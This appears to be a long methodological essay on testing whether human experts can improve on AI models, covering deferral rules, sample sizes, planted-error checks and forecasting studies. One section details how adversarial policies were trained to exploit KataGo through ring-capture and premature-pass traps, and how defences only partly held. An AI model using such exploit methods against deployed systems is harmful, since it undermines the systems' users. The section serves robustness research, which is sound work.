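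The oracle's gain therefore relies on hindsight. Some of it may come from positions where a person could have recognised that Maia's move was better, but we can't tell how much from the score. A useful control would be an oracle that chooses between Leela's move and one from a player with no special strengths, such as a slightly weaker copy of Leela. If that team gained almost as much, most of the original oracle's advantage would come from hindsight. Shoresh and Loewenstein don't report such a control. An oracle is more informative when it gains little, because a selector with less information is then unlikely to gain much either.

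### How many held-out cases a small gain needs

Of the 10,000 questions in the earlier example, 5% belong to a recognisable group where the model is right 60% of the time and the human 80%. Handing this group to the human raises overall accuracy by one percentage point. Suppose the probe has found exactly this rule and now has to show the gain on held-out questions.

The gain on a question is +1 if the rule hands it to the human and only the human is right, −1 if the rule hands it over and only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. If the human's and the model's errors are independent within the group, the probability of +1 is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.016, and the probability of −1 is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.006. The gain then has a mean of 0.010 and a variance of 0.016 + 0.006 − 0.010² = 0.0219.

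For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the measured gain has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. To reach this in 80% of samples, the true gain has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The required number of held-out cases is therefore

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.0219 / 0.010² ≈ 1,350.

Only about 30 of these questions affect the result. On average, the human is right and the model wrong on 22 of them, and the reverse is true on 8. The number of cases the hospital needs also depends on how the errors overlap. It needs about 610 if the human is wrong only on questions that the model also gets wrong, and about 1,850 if they are never wrong on the same question in the group.

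If the hospital already suspects that this group is the model's weak spot, it can test the idea with far fewer questions by asking the human only questions from the group. The gain per question is then 20 points instead of one, and 62 questions are enough.

A learned rule is usually less accurate than this. Suppose it hands the human only half of the weak group, plus an equal number of other questions on which the model is right 91.6% of the time and the human 80%. Its gain is only 0.2 points, and the hospital would need about 24,000 held-out questions to detect it. The Training and Sample premises are therefore connected, because a less accurate rule can require a far larger test.

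### Reporting a null result as an upper bound

"No significant gain" can describe a test of 200 films or 200,000. A more useful report gives the upper confidence bound, which is the largest gain the data don't rule out. Suppose two hospitals test the rule for the 5% group, and both measure a gain of exactly zero. The first used 1,000 held-out questions, so its standard error is 0.47 points and its 95% upper bound is 1.645 × 0.47, or 0.77 points. The second used 20,000 questions, so its bound is 0.17 points. If each hospital answers 50,000 questions a year and a wrong answer costs £200, the first may be losing up to £77,000 a year by not using the rule, and the second up to about £17,000, before paying for the human's time.

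This bound applies only to the rule that the probe tested. A trained rule that never defers, like the logistic regression in the chess study, has a gain of exactly zero on every case, so its standard error and upper bound are zero even if the test had only ten cases. To learn about the human, the hospital needs a bound on the gain of every rule in the class.

The hospital can limit how large a missed gain could be if the rules decide by question type. Suppose there are 20 equally common types, and on each the model is right 90% of the time and the human 80%, with independent errors. For each type, the hospital calculates a 99.75% upper confidence bound on how much better the human is than the model. It then multiplies each positive bound by that type's share of questions and adds the results. With at least 95% confidence, all 20 bounds hold and no rule that decides by type can gain more than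 this total.

With 2,000 held-out questions, 100 of each type, this total is typically between four and five points, even though the true gain is zero. With 10,000 questions, it is typically below 0.1 points. The human must answer all of these questions, including those that a trained rule would have left to the model.

### Why no test can cover every kind of knowledge

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can detect, in full generality, whether a human's answers add information to the features. This limit applies to ExpertTest, even though it seems to avoid the choice of a class by looking for any such information. If the features vary continuously, and a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% whenever the human adds nothing, then it has at most a 5% chance of detecting a human who does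 add something, however much data it uses.

Suppose the only feature is the model's output, a number with many decimal places, and the radiologist's answers correlate with the outcomes even among films with nearly the same output. She may know something that the output doesn't capture. Or the tenth decimal place of the output may happen to encode her answer, in which case her answer adds nothing to the exact output. Finite data can't distinguish the two situations, so a test that never reports knowledge in the second case can't detect it in the first.

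Every useful test therefore assumes something about the data. ExpertTest assumes that the human's answers change smoothly with the features, so they can't depend on a feature's tenth decimal place. Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on two good regressions, one predicting the human's answer from the features and the other predicting the outcome. The test multiplies the two residuals for each case and checks whether the products average to zero. It can miss information whose effects cancel out across cases. If the radiologist's answer of "collapsed" makes a collapsed lung more likely on bedside films and equally less likely on upright ones, the products can average to zero even though her answers are informative.

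The theorem doesn't apply if the features take only a few values. The Glasgow-Blatchford score in the emergency-room study has 24 possible values, so researchers can test for independence at each value and combine the results. A hospital could round its X-ray model's outputs into 20 bands to do the same. But a positive result could then mean only that the radiologist can distinguish cases within the same band, such as a 0.31 and a 0.34, which the model already does.

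The theorem also doesn't apply to the measured gain of a particular deferral rule. When answers are simply right or wrong, each case contributes −1, 0 or +1, and the hospital can test whether the average is positive without assuming smoothness. A null result from this test is valid, but only for that rule. For losses without an upper limit, such as the squared error in predicting the length of a hospital stay, testing an average also requires assumptions. Shah and Peters cite an older theorem by Bahadur and Savage that no useful test can tell whether an average is zero if the data could follow any distribution.

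### Planting errors to check the probe

The Class and Training premises are about what the probe would have done if there had been something to find. The hospital can check them by planting an error and running the probe again:

1. Choose a group of films, for example 5% of the total, that the available features can identify.
2. Change a third of the model's right answers in that group to wrong ones, so that its accuracy there falls from 90% to 60%.
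3. Run the entire probe, including training, without telling the people who run it which group it is.
4. Repeat with other groups and smaller errors, and record how often the probe reports a gain.

If the radiologist is right on 80% of each group, the best rule should gain about one percentage point. The hospital can also create a known skill by replacing the radiologist's answers in the group with correct ones, or by simulating the human entirely. Mozannar and colleagues simulated the human who recognised five of ten classes. The mixture-of-experts loss reached only 55.0% accuracy there, while another method reached 79.5%, which would have given anyone planning to use that loss a reason to doubt it.

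The higher the probe's detection rate, the more a null result should lower the hospital's estimate that the model has a weakness. Suppose the hospital initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a weakness worth one percentage point and a 50% chance that it has none. When there is no weakness, the probe gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the probe finds 80% of planted errors of this size, a null result lowers the probability of a weakness from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.95), or about 17%. If it finds only 30% of them, the probability is still about 42%.

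The hospital also needs to plant errors many times to estimate this rate precisely. If the probe finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. Reusing the same films takes none of the radiologist's time, so the hospital can do several hundred runs.

These rates apply only to the kinds of error the hospital planted. Film type is easy for a rule to learn, so a probe that always finds a planted error on bedside films may still miss one that depends on both film type and drains, or on a faint shadow in the image. The hospital should therefore plant some errors that are as hard to describe as the ones it suspects its radiologist can notice.

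## When a probe finds no gain: whether the human or the cases were the limit

Suppose the probe finds nearly all the errors that the hospital plants in its X-ray model but finds no gain from the radiologist's real answers. The learner is then unlikely to have missed a gain that was in the data. But the radiologist's recorded answers may not reflect what she can do (the Human premise), or the films in the probe may differ from the films the hospital will use the model on (the Cases premise).

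### What a recorded answer leaves out

A yes or no doesn't record how sure she is. Suppose she disagrees with the model on 100 films and is right on 50 of them, so following her on all 100 gains nothing. She is sure about 20 of them, and right on 18 of those. She is unsure about the other 80, and right on 32. If the hospital follows her only when she is sure, it fixes 18 errors and makes 2 new ones. A probe that records only yes or no can't find this gain of 16 films unless some feature of the films happens to predict when she is sure.

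Haste has a similar effect. The pathologists in the study by Wilder and colleagues read their slides under time pressure, so a null result might not have held for pathologists with more time. A radiologist who reads 2,000 old films for a probe, knowing that no patient depends on her answers, may also spend only a few seconds on each.

People who never learn whether they were right may keep using a bad rule. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged whether a person or a machine had written each text. Those who got feedback after each answer were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got none. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they relied on a flawed strategy, but no such group appeared among those with feedback. A radiologist who never hears what happened to her patients is in a similar position.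 If she is consistently wrong about some kind of film, a residual model that sees her answers could learn to reverse them, but a deferral rule would never send her those films.

### Answers, forecasts and reasons

Besides a clinician's diagnosis, the hospital can record her forecast of whether the model is wrong and her reason for it. Her diagnosis reflects her diagnostic skill, including anything she notices that nobody wrote down, but it doesn't show what she knows about the model. For example, a nurse might estimate hospital stays poorly but know the model's bias. A probe that recorded only her estimates would miss that knowledge, which her forecasts of the model's errors would show.

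In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. On each trial, people saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, an AI's claim about which of two colours had more dots, and the AI's confidence in that claim. They then said whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking at the dots couldn't help. People could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right. This relationship differed between four groups.

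| Group | When the AI was probably right | Correct forecasts, first ten trials | Correct forecasts, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident AI | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident AI | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The participants' own answers about the dots would not have helped a probe, but by the end most of them could forecast the AI's errors well. An ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time, so a residual model given the AI's confidence would have done even better. A person's forecast adds most when it relies on a clue that nobody has recorded.

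The hospital should also collect the radiologist's own reading before showing her the model's output and asking her to forecast its error. Otherwise, when she agrees with the model, the hospital can't tell whether she trusted it or reached the same answer alone. For this reason, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) let participants press a button to use the AI's answer but hid that answer from them.

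Her reason can reveal an error too rare to show up in either of the other records. For example, the surgical clip that confuses the model appears on only three films in a thousand. Suppose the model is right on 60% of those films and she is right on 80%. If she writes "the model takes the clip for the edge of the lung", the hospital can look up patients who had that operation and test her on their films. About 62 films are enough, as in the earlier example with the same accuracies, whereas a random sample would need about 20,000 films to include that many with a clip.

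People's reasons also show when they are right by accident. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must work out for themselves. In 144 recordings, the researchers found 15 conclusions that conflicted with how a game worked, 11 of which the players later corrected. One player believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, but later found that clicking its endpoint was enough. Someone who saw only the successful moves could not have known that the player's theory was wrong. Similarly, a radiologist who objects to the right films for the wrong reason may no longer pick the right ones when the hospital buys a new scanner.

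A written reason is only a hypothesis until the hospital tests it on new films. She also knows things she can't write down, as when she feels that something is wrong with an output but can't say what.

### How well people learn a model's errors

Li and Steyvers's participants improved in every group. The researchers counted people as non-learners if they were right on 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials, and 44% of the reversed group were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% of each other group. Most people begin by assuming that a confident AI is more likely to be right, and many participants never dropped that assumption. If the hospital's model is most often wrong when it is most confident, a null result from one radiologist may only show that she has kept the same assumption.

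In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions with the help of explanations and got feedback on each of 20 training trials. In training, the group whose explanations were always correct did better than chance on average, but the averages of the groups whose explanations were correct 85%, 70% or 55% of the time were indistinguishable from guessing. The 70% and 55% groups also stayed near chance in a later test without feedback. Twenty trials may be too few to learn from an unreliable clue, and many clues about a real model's errors are unreliable.

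Older studies also found that people's beliefs about an AI can survive a good deal of experience with it:

- In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people worked with an AI assistant to judge from videos whether blood vessels had stalled. Afterwards, 72% didn't know what types of errors it made or were unsure. Most people thought it made equally many errors on stalled and flowing vessels, including in the versions that the researchers had tuned to favour one of the two.
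- In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against this.
- In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), experienced players of the computer game StarCraft 2 held persistent false beliefs about an AI that played it. Examples that contrasted its good and bad behaviour helped to correct them.

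Li and Steyvers's AI was wrong about half the time, so each participant saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. If a hospital's model is wrong on 10% of films, a radiologist has to see about 250 confirmed diagnoses to meet as many errors, which takes six months at 40 a month. The hospital can shorten this by showing her a training set where half the films are model errors, each paired with a similar film that the model got right. It should tell her that errors are rarer in practice, then record her forecasts on new films. A null result after this training is much stronger evidence than one from a radiologist who has never seen the model fail.

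### Several experts at once

A probe often uses answers from several people because no single person has answered enough cases. Pooling their answers can hide an ability that only one of them has. Suppose the model is right on 60% of a recognisable group of films. Radiologist A is right on 80% of them, and B and C are each right on 50%, with independent errors.

If the probe records whichever radiologist was on duty, and each takes a third of the films, their average accuracy is 60%, the same as the model's, so the best deferral rule gains nothing. If the probe uses a majority vote, the vote is right 65% of the time and deferring gains five points. Deferring to A alone gains 20 points. If B and C always agree with the model, the majority vote always matches the model and deferring to it gains nothing.

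Xu and colleagues found that a majority of people recruited online was much less accurate than GPT-5-mini. This result is therefore evidence about the crowd, not about its best member. Running the probe separately for each person would address this, but it requires more answers from each person and a correction for the number of tests.

Pooling people's judgments helps when they are about equally good and make different errors. Three radiologists who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, are right almost 90% of the time by majority vote. Training can change how much people's errors overlap. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments with 576 medical novices who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. AI assistance during training made the novices more accurate, whether or not they had the AI when they later did the task.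 But novices who trained with AI shared more errors than those who had AI assistance only while doing the task. A majority vote can't remove an error that most of the voters share, so radiologists who all trained with the same AI system may gain less from pooling.

### A superhuman Go program that people can beat

The Cases premise fails when a person can influence which cases the model faces. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal weights.

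Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this kind of pass, the adversary lost every game.

Training against the protected version produced a different adversary and took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the added rule when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or *visits*, per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far beyond human strength. At 10 million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

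The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of position. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. Anyone who knows the trap can predict the direction of that error, so KataGo isn't efficient relative to them in these positions.

People could also use the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest on a popular Go server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

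Although the algorithm found the plan for beating KataGo, the expert did more than carry it out, because he learned a strategy that he could adapt to any game. A probe is supposed to help in this way, by finding a rule that a person can then apply. KataGo may well have been efficient relative to him before he studied the records.

### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary no longer beat the retrained program, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, and also tested two other defences. In one, an adversary found an attack and KataGo trained against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's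 type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

| Defence | Win rate of an adversary trained against it | What the Go expert managed without computer help |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version: ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | Won at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts, and at 4,096 visits with a larger ring on the third attempt |
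| Same version: "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones | 91% at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit, but failed at 256 and 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits | – |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits | Won at 65,536 visits |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version is superhuman at 64 visits. More search protects it somewhat. The ring attack's win rate against it fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. But a larger ring beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games at the same number of visits.

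Each defence worked against the attacks the program had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, each new version beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. A hospital that corrects its model's errors on bedside films and then tests it only on bedside films will get a similarly reassuring result, but that result won't reveal much about errors nobody has looked for yet.

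### Sampled cases and chosen cases

Suppose researchers had run a probe on KataGo in 2021, asking an expert for his move in every position of 10,000 ordinary games. KataGo's developer has estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the sample would have included about ten at most. A deferral rule can't learn much from ten games, and KataGo's move is better than the expert's in nearly all the other positions, so the rule would never have deferred to the expert. Even a perfect rule could have improved the results in at most 0.1% of games, yet the expert who knew how to create the ring won 14 games out of 15.

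Practical experience was falsely reassuring in the same way. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses.

The definition of efficiency used so far requires (Y − f) × h(I) to average zero for every rule h that the person could find and apply. That average depends on how common each kind of case is. Let Y be 1 if KataGo wins and 0 otherwise, f its forecast of winning just before the trap closes, and h equal to 1 if there is a ring and 0 otherwise. If f is 0.99 and KataGo wins one in 15 of the games with a ring, the residual Y − f averages about −0.92 in those games. If one ordinary game in 1,000 has a ring, the average of (Y − f) × h(I) over all games is about −0.0009, too small to notice. If the human can create a ring in every game, it is about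 −0.92.

A model is efficient on a distribution of cases if the average is zero for the mix of cases that arises in ordinary use. It is efficient relative to a human who chooses the cases only if the average is zero for every mix she can bring about. A probe on sampled cases tests only the first property.

The radiologist can't choose which patients arrive, so a test on sampled cases is the right one for the hospital. An insurer that uses the same model to approve claims needs the model to resist exploitation even by people who choose which cases to submit. Suppose the model wrongly reports a collapsed lung on 40% of healthy films that show a surgical clip, and these make up three in every thousand films. The hospital gets about one extra false alarm per thousand films. But a dishonest clinic that has noticed the pattern can send the insurer only these films and collect on 40% of them.

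Letting the human choose the cases is also an efficient way to look for errors. The hospital could let the radiologist search its archive, without seeing the diagnoses, and pick 100 films on which she expects the model to be wrong. If the model is wrong on 10% of all films, 100 films picked at random would include 16 or more errors only about 4% of the time. She might pick blurred films that the model is already unsure about, so the hospital should compare the number of errors with the number that the model's own probabilities imply for those films. The test is still limited by what she knows, and the Go expert might well have failed a similar one before he saw the adversary's games.

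### How long a null result lasts

A null result applies to the version of the model that the hospital tested. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the newest KataGo and another against an older, weaker version, and each did better against the version it was trained on. Their passing adversary won almost every game against the newest version without search, but only around 22% against the older one. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original ring attack as training went on. An update that makes the X-ray model more accurate could likewise introduce errors that the radiologist can predict.

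The human's performance can also change with experience. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses a doctor who predicts an outcome from test results and gradually learns how much weight each test deserves. In one example, the right weights for three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor starts with 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Her mean squared error is 0.14 if she sees no results. With all three results, it rises to 0.2525 on the first patient, because she puts far too much weight on the first test. If she learns the right weights from that patient, her error on every later one is zero. Someone who tested only her first answers would conclude that giving her the results made her worse.

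An algorithm that chose which results to show her only for accuracy on the next patient would leave out the first test. Her error would be 0.0925 on the first patient and stay at 0.09 on all later ones, because she would never learn what the first test means. Similarly, a radiologist who sees only the films on which the model is unsure can't learn where it is confidently wrong, so her forecasts may show no gain however long she has worked with it.

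Human ability can also decline. He et al. cite a study in which students did worse after losing access to an AI that had given them complete solutions to mathematics problems. If the radiologist stops reading films carefully because the model usually gets them right, a later null result may show only that she has lost a skill.

The hospital should therefore report a null result with the model's version, the date, and the number of confirmed diagnoses the radiologist had seen alongside the model's outputs. It should repeat the probe after every model update, and once she has had another few hundred chances to see where the model fails.

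## What probes of recent AI systems have found

Most experiments that put people and AI systems together have not used a probe. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, with 370 measured effects. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to gain when people alone did better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI did better. These results show little about efficiency, because in a typical experiment people saw the AI's advice and decided for themselves how to use it. A radiologist who overrules the model on the wrong films lowers the team's score even if her readings contain information that a trained rule could use. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's language models.

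### Do language models and people make the same forecasting errors?

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with people on two forecasting tasks. One used 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The other asked for the effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

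To see what a positive correlation means for correcting the model, suppose both parties' errors average zero. Under squared error, the best weighted average gives the human a positive weight only if

correlation of the errors < typical size of the model's error / typical size of the human's error.

If a human's errors are typically twice as large as the model's, the correlation between their errors has to be below 0.5 for her judgment to get a positive weight. A human who is more accurate than the model always gets a positive weight.

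On the survey experiments, the people were more accurate than the model, with a mean squared error of 0.0104 against 0.0285. Assuming the errors average zero, the best mixture of their forecasts puts almost 80% of the weight on the people and has an error of about 0.009, less than a third of the model's. The model is therefore far from efficient relative to these forecasters. Byun and Wilder tested whether the model helps the people and found that it barely does. Rescaling the human forecasts lowers their error to 0.00524, and adding the model's forecasts lowers it only to 0.00510.

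The ForecastBench result is harder to interpret. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and the model's had 0.451, but answering 0.5 to every question would give 0.25. Rescaling reduces the human error to 0.154. The raw forecasts evidently aren't ordinary probabilities, so I wouldn't rely much on the 0.963.

Two cautious forecasters with independent information can also have errors this highly correlated, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose each gives about 0.6 to events that happen and 0.4 to events that don't, with independent scatter of 0.1. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.94. But if a forecast above 0.5 counts as a yes, each forecaster is wrong 16% of the time, while their average is wrong only 8% of the time. A better test is whether the human forecast still helps to predict the outcome once the model's forecast is known.

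People and AI systems may share errors for deeper reasons. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, which ask the solver to infer a rule from a few example pairs of coloured grids. Both people and open-weight reasoning models tended to oversimplify the rule or adopt one that fits only some of the examples. These errors are similar in kind, but people and models can still make them on different puzzles.

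### Adding human forecasts to strong AI forecasts

The most direct test is in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater. The system it describes runs a language model with access to news searches several times on each question, has a supervising agent resolve disagreements, and then adjusts the final probability. On 498 ForecastBench questions, its Brier score was 0.1076, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.1110 scored by the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

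One test combined the system's forecast with the price on a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome and the price works as a probability. A regression fitted the two weights, which had to add up to 1. This is a version of the forecast-encompassing test, and it was scored on questions left out of the fitting.

On 1,610 questions from busy markets, the AI system alone scored 0.126, the market 0.111 and the combination 0.106. The market's weight in the combination was 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.80. The AI system was clearly not efficient relative to the market, and the market wasn't efficient relative to the AI system either. The effective sample is smaller than 1,610 because the questions come from five dates in each of 322 markets, and all five questions from a market share an outcome.

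On 76 easier questions, the AI system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, where lower is better. Combining them by regression gave 0.079, slightly worse than the AI system alone. This is weak evidence that the market price adds nothing, because the interval for the market's weight runs from 0 to 0.58. The system may also have already seen the price. In a separate experiment on similar questions, it scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it. If the version in the regression had the price as an input, adding it again could hardly help, and the improvement from 0.085 to 0.075 is the better measure of what the price contributes.

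A market price is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, because some traders may use AI models themselves.

*ForecastGym* (2026) also combined models with a market. The best of its four language models scored 0.217 (lower is better), the mean of all four 0.219, and the market 0.176. Blending the mean with the market scored 0.189 with half the weight on the market and 0.179 with 80%. Both blends beat the models, so the models are not efficient relative to the market.

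But the models had nothing to give back. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a study of ensembles made only of AI forecasters, sets out the classical result that the squared error of an average equals the average error of its members minus a term for how much they differ. Here the members' errors average 0.1975, and the equal blend's score of 0.189 means that their differences removed about 0.0085. Working through the same algebra for other weights, a blend with weight w on the models scores about

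0.176 + 0.009w + 0.034w².

This rises as soon as w is above zero, so no positive weight on the models would have beaten the market alone. The best deferral rule these figures support is to use the market every time.

A model can be efficient relative to a crowd of generalists but not relative to market traders. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the market's Brier score, even after allowing for the market's ability to keep updating. An earlier study had found that such a group matched a human crowd. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to the kind of crowd. In the earlier study, generalists answered once, simultaneously, with no special stake in being right. Traders choose questions they know about and respond to each other.

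Human forecasters don't always help, however. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had people and language models predict how new ventures would turn out before anyone knew the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single forecaster, and no human-AI pair did better than Gemini alone. Combining its predictions with those of the best human expert gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes. The only pair that improved on Gemini combined it with a second language model, and the gain was marginal. As with the nurse's estimates of hospital stays, a regression that learned how much weight to give each expert could still have found a small gain.

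*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* combined forecasts only after everyone had made them. Other studies let people work with the AI, but often used a different baseline. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made human forecasters more accurate even when the assistant was deliberately overconfident. That improvement is relative to people working alone, so it does not show whether people could have improved the assistant's forecasts.

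### A predictable bias towards 0.5

The same Bridgewater report contains a successful residual correction that needs no human forecast. According to the report, language models hedge, often giving something like 0.6 for an event whose true probability is 0.85. Alur and colleagues corrected this by converting each probability p to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), multiplying by √3 and converting back. This changes a forecast of 0.6 to 0.67, and one of 0.8 to 0.92.

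On the 498 questions, applying the multiplier lowered the Brier score of the average of the model's forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The multiplier came from an earlier theoretical paper, so it can't have been tuned to these questions. A multiplier fitted on a different benchmark lowered the score less, to 0.1104.

Anyone who knows that language models hedge can make this correction with a calculator, so the uncorrected forecasts are not epistemically efficient relative to such a person, even one who knows nothing about the events. The finished system includes the correction, which removes most of this advantage. Some hedging may remain, since the best multiplier for the system's forecasts on these questions was 2.27, but the researchers found that figure using the answers to those questions.

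### A human-AI team in inventory control

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can correct an AI system while they work with it. In its game, a player repeatedly decides how much of a product to order. Unsold stock costs money, and orders may take time to arrive. The score is the player's profit divided by the maximum possible profit, which comes from meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock.

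A standard ordering algorithm recommends a quantity each period, and a language-model agent sees the recommendation and can override it. The study's main results for this agent use Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played up to three games each, one with each of three kinds of help, for a total of 187 games.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordering algorithm alone | 0.376 |
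| Person, advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language-model agent, advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Agent, with a person giving written guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm and the agent | 0.534 |

The better of the person and the agent, chosen separately for each game, averaged 0.484. The team that left the final decision to the person beat this by 0.050, or about 10% (p = 0.0001). The "person alone" in this comparison already had the algorithm's advice, so the experiment didn't test anyone without it.

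Players could use the agent's recommendations as they chose, and nobody trained a deferral rule or asked them to predict the agent's errors. The researchers did record how far each order departed from the agent's recommendation, which gives some evidence about where the gain came from. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way, so the agent sometimes ordered too little. In the later periods of that game, players consistently ordered more than it recommended. In another game, which involved a blazer, they ordered less than the agent recommended in summer and more as autumn approached.

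In the game with lost orders, players were correcting a predictable error. The screen showed them the product, the dates, past demand and the stock in transit, which was roughly the same information the agent had, so their advantage seems to come from how they used it. The evidence is indirect, though, because players also departed from the advice after sudden jumps in demand, and an average departure doesn't show whether each change helped. A residual model could test this by trying to predict the shortfall in the agent's orders from features such as how long a shipment is overdue. If it succeeded, the developers could write the rule into the agent and do without the player.

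Baek and colleagues also estimate how many players benefited. No player faced the same game both with and without the agent's help, so the researchers compare the two distributions of scores. If 80% of people would score at most 0.5 without the team, and only 20% of team players do, then at least 60% must have gained from the team. The researchers conclude that, depending on the game, at least 30% to 60% of players did better in the team than either they or the agent would have done alone. This is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because someone who changed the agent's orders at random would also beat its score in some games. In the game with the 30% figure, the estimated average benefit was slightly negative, at −0.012.

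The small p-value also concerns only the players, because the experiment used just three games and the analysis held them fixed. The experiment shows that many people can improve on this agent in these situations, but it did not measure how often such situations occur in a real warehouse.

### Checking and rating what AI systems write

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, comes much closer to a deferral probe. An AI fact-checker and 475 people recruited online judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The fact-checker, which searches the web, ran 50 times on each sentence. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with it.

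The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, individual people on 75.1% and a majority vote of the people on 80.6%. The deferral rule used the majority vote whenever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. This applied to 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the vote 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose 1.6 percentage points to 89.3%. If the AI's and the vote's errors on those 280 sentences are independent, the standard error of the gain is about 0.6 points.

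The true gain is probably smaller than 1.6 points, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. That choice alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI. When practised raters judged the sentences again later, the same threshold gave 90.3%, but this doesn't test the rule on new sentences. The reference answers also came from human raters, so some of the agreement between raters and reference answers may reflect shared habits.

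A similar rule gained only 0.4 points in the test by Xu and colleagues, where people did worse than the AI even when it was least confident. In the DeepMind test, the AI's accuracy fell faster than people's as its confidence dropped, and eventually fell below theirs.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping the raters on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Showing them only the AI's search results and quoted passages, without its verdict, helped most. With this help, a majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. People judged the evidence the AI had found better than the AI did, which again suggests that they have an advantage in processing.

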